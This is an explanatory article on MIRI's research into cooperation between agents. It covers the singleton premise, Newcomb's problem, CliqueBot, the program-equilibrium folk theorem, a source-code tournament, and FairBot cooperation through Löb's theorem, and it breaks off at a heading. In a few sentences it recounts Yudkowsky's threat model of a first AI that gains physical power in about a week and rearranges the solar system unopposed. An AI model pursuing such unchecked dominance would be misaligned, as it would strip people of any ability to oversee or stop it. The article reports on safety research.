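# Research on cooperation between agents at MIRI: program equilibrium, modal agents, logical counterfactuals and acausal trade

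## A research programme that expected one dominant AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Some of its best-known mathematics is about cooperation. Researchers at MIRI and their collaborators studied programs that read each other's source code before playing a game, and proved that such programs can cooperate where standard game theory predicts mutual betrayal. Related work at the institute and in the community around it covers how an agent should reason about choices it will not make, whether agents that can never communicate could still strike bargains, and how an agent should respond to threats.

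All of this work needs at least two agents. But Yudkowsky thought the first sufficiently capable AI would probably have no equals, and he planned MIRI's research around that expectation.

### MIRI and Friendly AI

The institute began from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine smart enough to improve its own design would become smarter still, find further improvements, and soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

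The remedy was called "Friendly AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term for a benevolent AI and tried to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. The capital letter marks a technical sense, in which a Friendly AI must have goals that are good for people and keep those goals while it rewrites itself. From about 2015 researchers used the term "AI alignment" instead, according to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a page on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded.

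For most of its first decade the institute did little mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, explained why it turned to technical research in a strategy conversation, published as a transcript (MIRI, 2014). The staff had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training, and other groups had since taken over those jobs. He came to favour technical research in early 2013, partly because he thought nobody else would do it. He also expected that some strategic insights would come only from trying to build the systems, and he had noticed that academics were more interested in theorems than in strategy papers. Yudkowsky was then writing up open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser, Louie Helm and Malo Bourgon ran the administration and the workshops. Paul Christiano, a young theoretical computer scientist, was developing a probabilistic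 treatment of mathematical logic that had come out of a workshop in November 2012.

The others in the conversation were sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. MIRI's leaders have since concluded that their research did not succeed, and the institute now argues for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

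### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for a world with one dominant power, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

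The definition allows the agency to take many forms. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it by treating one another better than they treated outsiders. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

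According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they compete for. In a world of many independent powers, each may have reason to keep racing although all would prefer to stop. A singleton can stop the race because no independent powers remain at the top level. The drawback is that everything depends on a single power. A badly run state may lose people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, but a bad singleton faces neither pressure because it has no neighbours.

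Bostrom's singleton is the only decision-maker within causal reach. He allowed that the universe could contain many singletons, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. He also denied that a world government on Earth would count as one if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

Bostrom thought that life originating on Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open. One route he considered was a decisive lead in AI, but support for some form of world government might also build up gradually or after a catastrophe. The LessWrong entry *Singleton* gives more prominence to machines, and this narrower picture is the one that matters for MIRI. The entry's first example is an artificial general intelligence that has gone through an intelligence explosion, and it adds that a singleton might obliterate the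 civilisation that produced it.

### How firmly MIRI held the premise

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is more or less premised on a single dominant AI. It discusses what task to give a superintelligence once somebody knows how to build one safely. Yudkowsky proposed that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and that it act where those wishes agree. He planned for one project to solve the technical problems and start its superintelligence before anybody else built one carelessly. He did not regard this arrangement as permanent. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might lead the first system to be replaced with a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, but only because the first system would have the power to put any of these in place.

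Yudkowsky did briefly consider the possibility of a second project. He asked whether several cautious teams, all wanting to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial goals, would still have something to fight over. He wrote that he did not know, since he knew of at most one such team. He guessed that the teams could agree not to care, and offered the maxim "A determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate on the Prisoner's Dilemma." This is a thin argument, because an altruist can always choose to cooperate, but the difficulty is getting the other player to do the same. The maxim also concerns the programmers, and the essay does not discuss how their machines would deal with each other.

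Yudkowsky argued for the premise in a chapter he drafted in 2006, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. For this to happen, the AI's intelligence would have to jump sharply, for instance when it became able to improve itself, and it would have to find a fast route from thinking to physical power. He imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build the first molecular machines, all in about a week. After that it could rearrange the solar system unopposed. He cited our own species as a precedent, since it got only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

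Yudkowsky concluded from this that if there was a first-mover effect, persuading most AI developers to be careful would not be enough, because a single careless developer could cause a global catastrophe. But it would be enough for one careful developer to finish first, and Friendly AI would have to work only once, in one place. He admitted that he could not calculate how likely sharp jumps were, but he thought them more likely than not.

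He also had a reason that did not depend on the forecast. A strategy designed for slow-growing AIs fails catastrophically if a first mover appears, whereas preparation for a first mover should still be useful if none does, and one could then switch to making the majority of AIs Friendly. This is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't account for the possibility that research on an AI without rivals might not cover how AIs should treat their rivals.

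The economist Robin Hanson disputed the forecast, expecting instead that many competing developers would advance more or less together. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" stands for the sudden jump. In a blog post from the same exchange, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky pictured a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and folds up when nobody needs it any longer. He called this the thought of a merely human mind and said he was barred from programming it into the machine. Whether one AI or many would emerge was still under discussion in 2013, when Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* included a section contrasting local and distributed explosions.

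The claim had become weaker by the time MIRI set out its technical programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote of "autonomous agents that will have a dominant ability to determine the future". They used the plural and did not predict that one agent would prevail over the others. By dominance they meant dominance over people. Their open problems nevertheless mostly concern one agent at a time: how it should model a world that contains it, how it can trust a smarter successor, how its makers can correct it, and how it can learn what they value.

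Yudkowsky was also flexible about who would build the machine, a separate question from how many there would be. In the conversation MIRI published, he summed up the mission as "just go do it", but added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement and that any project would do if it had taken safety seriously from the start.

### Games and decisions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each player.

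| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2 each | 0 for the first, 3 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 3 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for the second player. So both defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. When the same players meet repeatedly, the prospect of later punishment can lead them to cooperate. Cooperation is harder to achieve in a single round, which is the case that matters here.

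Game theorists describe this result using the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Switching to defection from mutual cooperation raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

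Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, objected to this reasoning in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if both players are perfectly rational, and each knows the other is, they will reach the same answer to the same problem. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. He called this superrationality. The argument is fragile because it requires both players to reason this way and to know that the other does too. When Hofstadter put a version of the game to twenty friends, fourteen defected.

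The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Because the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. Yet if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000.

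An agent following causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. It takes both boxes, because its choice cannot affect what the predictor did earlier. An agent following evidential decision theory takes only the closed box, because it chooses the action with the highest expected value given that it takes that action.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, tells an agent to pick the best overall policy and to treat its choice as the output of a computation that may also occur elsewhere, for instance in the predictor's model of the agent. It also recommends taking only the closed box. UDT and evidential decision theory disagree if both boxes are transparent and the player sees the million. The evidential agent then takes both boxes, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what they contain. The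 UDT agent still takes only the box with the million, because having that policy leads the predictor to fill the box.

The same disagreement arises when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, an example Soares and Fallenstein used. Neither copy can influence the other, so an agent following causal decision theory treats its opponent's move as fixed and defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that recognises that both must act alike cooperates and gets 2. Soares and Fallenstein regarded the causal answer as a mistake, and wrote that UDT systematically outperforms causal decision theory. Defenders of the causal theory reply that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent is not at fault for meeting it. The dispute is partly about whether to assess the single act or the kind of agent that performs it, and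 someone designing an agent can hardly avoid assessing the kind of agent.

### Proofs about programs

An agent can exploit its resemblance to another agent only if it can establish what the other will do. In much of MIRI's work, agents establish this by mathematical proof.

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a simple program can do it. A program can also search for a proof of a given sentence by checking every string of symbols in order of length, and it will eventually find one if one exists.

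Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction: if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. We can also use PA to reason about computer programs, because a program, its input and every step of its run can be encoded as numbers.

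For example, a program might take a natural number n, compute n × (n + 1), and output "cooperate" if the result is even and "defect" if it is odd. Testing can't establish that it always cooperates, because there are infinitely many inputs, but a short proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) can. For n = 0, the result is 0, which is even. Moving from n to n + 1 changes the result from n × (n + 1) to (n + 1) × (n + 2), an increase of 2 × (n + 1). This increase is even, so the result stays even, and by induction the program cooperates on every input.

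We can call this last statement p. Logicians write □p, read "box p", for the statement that p is provable in the formal system under discussion, here PA. Proofs can be encoded as numbers too, so □p is a statement of arithmetic, and PA can be used to reason about what PA can prove. Whenever PA proves a statement p, it also proves □p, in effect by checking the proof.

The statements p and □p still differ in meaning, because p is about what a program does and □p is about whether a certain proof exists. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, some true statements have no proof in it, including the statement that PA is consistent. The next results depend on Löb's theorem, which establishes when PA can prove that □p implies p.

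### A plan for one, theorems about two

One of the promising recent results that Soares and Fallenstein listed was a model by Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and two others. In it, agents can read each other's source code and base their decisions on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these agents reliably cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with an opponent that defects against them.

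This result is odd for a programme that expected one dominant AI. The theorem concerns two players who need each other's cooperation and cannot overpower each other. A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and the first mover in Yudkowsky's chapter would have secured its position before a second AI arrived.

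## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves

The idea that programs could cooperate by reading each other's code is about thirty years older than MIRI's theorem. Economists and computer scientists discovered it several times from 1984 onwards and kept arriving at the same short program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else.

### The program game

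In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The program takes the source code of the other player's program as input and outputs an action. The players then get the payoffs that the original game assigns to those actions. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both share, but each would most like to keep their own disk private while the other shares, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

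A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own program. If players A and B submit programs p and q, with expected payoffs U_A(p, q) and U_B(p, q), the pair is a program equilibrium when no program p′ makes U_A(p′, q) greater than U_A(p, q) and no program q′ makes U_B(p, q′) greater than U_B(p, q).

The rules also have to cover programs that never finish. An obvious strategy is to run the opponent's program and see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by using a programming language without loops, in which every program stops.

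The simplest programs ignore their input. DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other, but letting them do so adds better equilibria.

### CliqueBot

The program that the early papers share has been known as CliqueBot since Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it that name:

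```
CliqueBot(opponent's source code):
    if the opponent's source code is identical to mine:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by switching.

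Defecting is still better against any fixed action of the opponent. But the players choose programs, and switching to one that defects also changes the opponent's action.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament between five DefectBots and five copies of CliqueBot, which he called MIRROR, with every program playing every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 points in each of its four games against copies of itself and 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots, for a total of 13. If only two of the ten programs were CliqueBots, each would still score 10, against 9 for each DefectBot. A single CliqueBot would score 9, the same as the DefectBots.

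CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison, but it can't store a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Programmers solve this problem with quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a program stores part of its text and uses that part twice.

Howard's version, written in BASIC, has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 repeat those instructions as data, each with the word DATA in front, and the last line marks the end. The program first compares its stored data with the opponent's first 18 lines. It then adds the word DATA to the front of each stored line and compares the result with the opponent's next 18 lines. If everything matches, including the closing line, the opponent is an exact copy.

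### Found several times

Preston McAfee, an economist then at the University of Western Ontario, described a self-recognising program in an unpublished article in 1984. Howard, who worked at the London School of Economics, found the same result independently and learned of McAfee's article just before his own paper was printed.

Howard was interested in the argument for cooperation that Hofstadter called superrationality, which he traced back to 1966 and the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The argument raises awkward questions about free will and about whether one player's choice can in any sense determine the other's. Howard avoided these questions by replacing the people with programs. A program can check whether its opponent is like it, and nobody has to assume that either program is rational.

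He took the setting from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (their programs encoded as numbers) written on their foreheads. In *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987), Binmore supposed that players could exchange these numbers before a game. Barasz and colleagues point out that he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. They quote his objection to theories in which a rational player can cope only with opponents who reason as he does. Binmore compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. He thought rational behaviour should include the ability to exploit bad play.

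CliqueBot meets part of this objection. It checks whether its opponent is a copy of itself instead of assuming so, and it exploits CooperateBot, getting 3. But it defects against every program that isn't a copy, including those that would have cooperated in return for cooperation.

In *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998), the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who credited Howard and McAfee, explained why players can base cooperation on likeness. He considered the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", where C stands for cooperating. If both players adopt this rule, it does not determine what they do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. A player who cooperates if and only if the opponent is like him avoids this problem, because he can check this by reading the opponent's program. MIRI's researchers later used proofs to make the first rule work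 too.

Tennenholtz, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, named the concept "program equilibrium". He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

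### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which other outcomes are possible in a program equilibrium. His result depends on each player's punishment payoff, which is the lowest expected payoff the other players can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent always defects can get at most 1.

The theorem applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. In such a game, a combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and it gives every player at least their punishment payoff.

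To prove this, Tennenholtz extended CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which specifies each player's part in a plan and how to punish each player. If all the texts match, each program uses its player's number to find its part and carries it out. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player.

Suppose A and B agree on a plan in which A cooperates 60% of the time and B always cooperates. A gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, for an average of 2.4. B gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Both do better than the punishment payoff of 1. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B is better off accepting the plan. A cannot gain by cooperating less often either, because A would have to submit a different program, and B's program would then defect.

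More generally, if A cooperates with probability r and B always cooperates, A gets 3 − r and B gets 2r. B accepts only if 2r is at least 1, so r must be at least 1/2.

| A's rate of cooperation | A's payoff | B's payoff | Program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Yes, but B gains nothing over mutual defection |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.8 | No, B would do better with DefectBot |

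Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the first one, about repeated games, was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Program games do not need later rounds for punishment, since the programs detect a deviation before they act.

The result also doesn't depend on the use of computer programs. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar theorem for two players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. It shows that a single game of voluntary commitments has equilibria for all the payoffs that meet the two conditions. An earlier version of the work, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, mentions legal contracts, which bind each party on condition that the other is bound, and shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. Such promises can keep prices at the level a monopolist would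 charge, so this kind of cooperation can be bad for everyone else.

The theorem shows that many agreements are stable, but it doesn't determine which one the players will reach. A would prefer the 50% plan and B would prefer an equal one, and if they submit programs for different plans, both programs punish immediately. Choosing among equilibria is a bargaining problem, which MIRI's researchers studied separately.

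### An extra space

Even players who want the same plan have to write it identically. If one of two CliqueBots has an extra space in its text, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Howard foresaw a population divided into many types with only minute differences, where programs cooperated within their type but not with other types. He added that this was "scarcely unknown in the real world".

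Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, gave another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview with Daniel Filan. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". A human reader would take these to mean the same thing, but the two programs defect against each other. Filan pointed out that they don't behave identically, because each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

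This may not matter if the players can talk beforehand, since one can send the other a program and ask them to submit it too. But it matters when people write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, and especially when the programs do much besides play this game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

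Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in everything else, though those parts would still have to match exactly. This suggestion also answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one player. So does another of his examples, a pair of different programs that each cooperate with the other but not with copies of themselves. Barasz and colleagues considered giving a program a list of acceptable opponents, but objected that the programmer would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it. They wanted a program that could determine this itself.

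Comparing programs by their behaviour is hard because, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every possible pair of programs whether they behave alike. A program can still establish how particular opponents behave, but it has to analyse or run them, while comparing their source code with its own is trivial.

### What people submitted

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which every program could read its opponent's source code. He received 21 entries and ran each one once against every other. No program played against a copy of itself, so a CliqueBot would have defected against everyone unless another entrant had submitted the same source code.

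According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013), the top three programs ignored their opponents' code altogether and chose at random. Luck played a large part in this. Three entrants had submitted programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28 although they behaved identically. A participant then ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the order:

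| Entrant | What the program did | Score | Average over 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal odds | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent's code, but ended up always defecting | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against all but the three unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
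| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched its opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

The two programs with the best averages defected almost all the time, and did well because many of the others failed to predict this. One participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's entry would also always have cooperated with a plain DefectBot.

The program in last place shows how searching an opponent's code for words can go wrong. It cooperated with selbram's program because the code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words it searched for. The words were somewhat associated with sophisticated programs, but they did not indicate whether a program would cooperate.

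Another entrant, BloodyShrimp, tried to make a program recognise itself by a token in its code, "LightninRoy", and afterwards jokingly advised future entrants to include the token in theirs. An uncooperative program could include it too. Howard had described the same weakness in biology, using the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them generous to anyone else with one, but a mutant with the beard and without the generosity could then take advantage of them. CliqueBot avoids this problem by comparing the whole program, but it therefore rejects every program that isn't an exact copy.

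Checking the opponent's behaviour did not work well either. Many programs ran their opponent's code to see what it would do, but an opponent that chooses at random may cooperate in the trial run and defect in the real game. One of the more elaborate entries crashed whenever it simulated a program that tried to run other code. The tournament had few entries, many of them simple and some faulty, so it is better evidence of how hard such programs are to write than of which strategy is best.

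Users of the prediction-market site Manifold later held similar contests with very short programs. The rules in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament?* limited programs to 300 characters of JavaScript and gave each one its own source code as well as its opponent's, so no program needed to quine. In *which 240 character program wins*, where 1 meant cooperation and 0 meant defection, one entry counted the ones and zeros in its opponent's code.

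Filan took part in a Manifold tournament where many programs searched their opponent's code for text that would by itself mean cooperation. He thought this did not quite make sense on careful thought, but that such tricks were better than nothing for a program with little room or time for analysis. Entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third, and then bet on the third. The two programs could easily have recognised the third by its text, because he would have written all three.

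## FairBot: cooperating when cooperation can be proved

Rubinstein's rule, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", doesn't determine what two players who both adopt it will do. Both will cooperate if we change the rule slightly, so that each player is a program that cooperates when it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages.

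### From a forum puzzle to a paper

The idea first appeared on LessWrong in 2010, when Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich writing as Cousin it, posted *AI cooperation in practice*. He imagined two programs that receive each other's source code. Each searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that both programs will output the same action, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev argued that both would cooperate. He had been studying the logic for only four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete, but other users checked it and the idea turned out to be sound.

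According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation*, a history based on conversations with many of the contributors, Slepnev posted a formal model of UDT in December 2011. He had developed it with Vladimir Nesov, a computer science student in Moscow. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a mathematics student at Stanford, used the model to prove cooperation in Peano Arithmetic. Their success encouraged the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire to formalise timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that had helped inspire UDT. In August 2012 Slepnev found a fatal flaw in LaVictoire's agent. The next month LaVictoire fixed it by having the agent move between different formal systems, and he began drafting a paper.

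MIRI held a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, where LaVictoire gave a tutorial on his agent. The participants adjusted it and arrived at a class of agents. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, both Google engineers, wrote a program that works out how any two agents in this class will play. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano devised PrudentBot, an improvement on FairBot. LaVictoire posted a draft on LessWrong in June, and in December Fallenstein found a gap in the argument and filled it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* came out in January 2014.

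MIRI presented the paper as one of the clearer examples of theoretical progress from Friendly AI research. However, most of the contributors worked or studied elsewhere, and the central proof is older than the workshop. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

### Proving instead of running

If two programs each try to run the other, neither finishes. In *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal explanation of the paper, Alice's algorithm runs Bob's, which runs hers, and so on.

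FairBot looks for a proof instead:

```
FairBot(opponent's source code):
    if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

Like CliqueBot, FairBot uses quining to refer to itself. It searches through possible proofs for one that shows its opponent cooperates, and never runs the opponent. A proof can show what a program does without running it, just as the short induction proof about n × (n + 1) covers infinitely many inputs. If the opponent also searches for proofs, FairBot doesn't have to carry out that search, because it can use a proof about the search's result.

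A search with no limit would run forever if no proof existed. Barasz and colleagues therefore treated their agents as formulas of arithmetic, so that an agent's action depends only on whether a proof exists. Programs that stop searching at some maximum proof length can also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It is therefore unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects. PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so both programs defect. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects too. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting.

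So no program can get more than 2 against FairBot, because to get 3 it would have to defect while FairBot cooperated. This means that two FairBots are a program equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it isn't obvious that they do. Both cooperate if each can prove that the other will, and both defect if neither can. Oesterheld told Filan that one would intuitively expect the same endless loop as when programs run each other.

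### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to a sentence of this kind, because FairBot cooperates with itself exactly when PA proves that it does.

Löb's theorem is more general. If PA proves □p → p ("if p is provable, then p is true"), then PA proves p. So PA proves □p → p only for statements p that it can also prove. This is surprising because we believe that whatever PA proves is true, so one might expect PA to prove □p → p for every p.

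A reader of *Intuitive cooperation* found this unfair. He was sure he would never claim that 2+2=3, so he thought he could promise that if he ever claimed it, it would be true, without ever claiming it. Another reader pointed out that people can contradict themselves without asserting everything, whereas a formal system that proves one contradiction proves every statement. If PA could prove that it will never prove 2+2=3, it would prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that it can do this only if it is inconsistent.

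The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves a statement, PA also proves that the statement is provable.
- PA proves that if an implication and its first part are both provable, then so is its second part. Joining the two proofs gives the new one.
- PA proves □q → □□q for every statement q. In other words, PA can itself establish that whatever is provable is provably provable.

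It also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then p". L refers to itself much as a quining program does, and a standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a sentence exists for any p. Suppose that PA proves □p → p.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L → □(□L → p) | L is equivalent to □L → p, so a proof of L yields a proof of □L → p |
| 2 | □L → (□□L → □p) | From line 1, by joining proofs |
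| 3 | □L → □□L | Whatever is provable is provably provable |
| 4 | □L → □p | From lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □L → p | From line 4 and the assumption that □p → p |
| 6 | L | Line 5 is equivalent to L |
| 7 | □L | PA has just proved L |
| 8 | p | From lines 5 and 7 |

Informally, if L were provable, p would be provable, so by assumption p would be true. But "if L is provable, then p" is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and p follows.

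Only line 5 uses the assumption. If PA proved □p → p for every p, it could prove every p by the same argument, including false ones. Slepnev wrote the argument out in 2010 as twelve pieces of code, with limits on proof length.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove □p → p from FairBot's code, since FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p. So the proof FairBot searches for exists, and FairBot cooperates.

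That argument requires the two players to be the same program, so that p describes both of their actions. Barasz and colleagues called this a "tidy logical accident" and gave a second proof for two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
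| 1 | □A → B | The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first does |
| 2 | □B → A | The first FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the second does |
| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | From lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | From lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A and B | From line 5, by Löb's theorem |

Line 5 has the form □p → p, where p is now the statement that both programs cooperate. This implication holds because each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so neither could guarantee it alone.

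These proofs don't depend on cooperation being good for the players. If we swap the two labels in FairBot's code, the program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of this program defect against each other. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan compared the original FairBot to a self-fulfilling prophecy and said the programmer should set up a good one.

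The swapped program also does badly against FairBot. To prove that the swapped program cooperates, PA would have to prove that there is no proof of FairBot's defection. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that there is no proof of the swapped program's cooperation. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof would amount to proving PA's consistency, which PA can't do. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while the swapped program cooperates and gets 0.

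This is also why two ordinary FairBots don't settle on defection. LaVictoire explained, when he announced the draft in 2013, that a short proof of one program's cooperation leads to a short proof of the other's. The same doesn't happen with defection, because FairBot defects only if there is no proof of cooperation, and PA cannot prove that there is none. PA can't even prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, although we can easily see that it does.

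### What makes the cooperation robust

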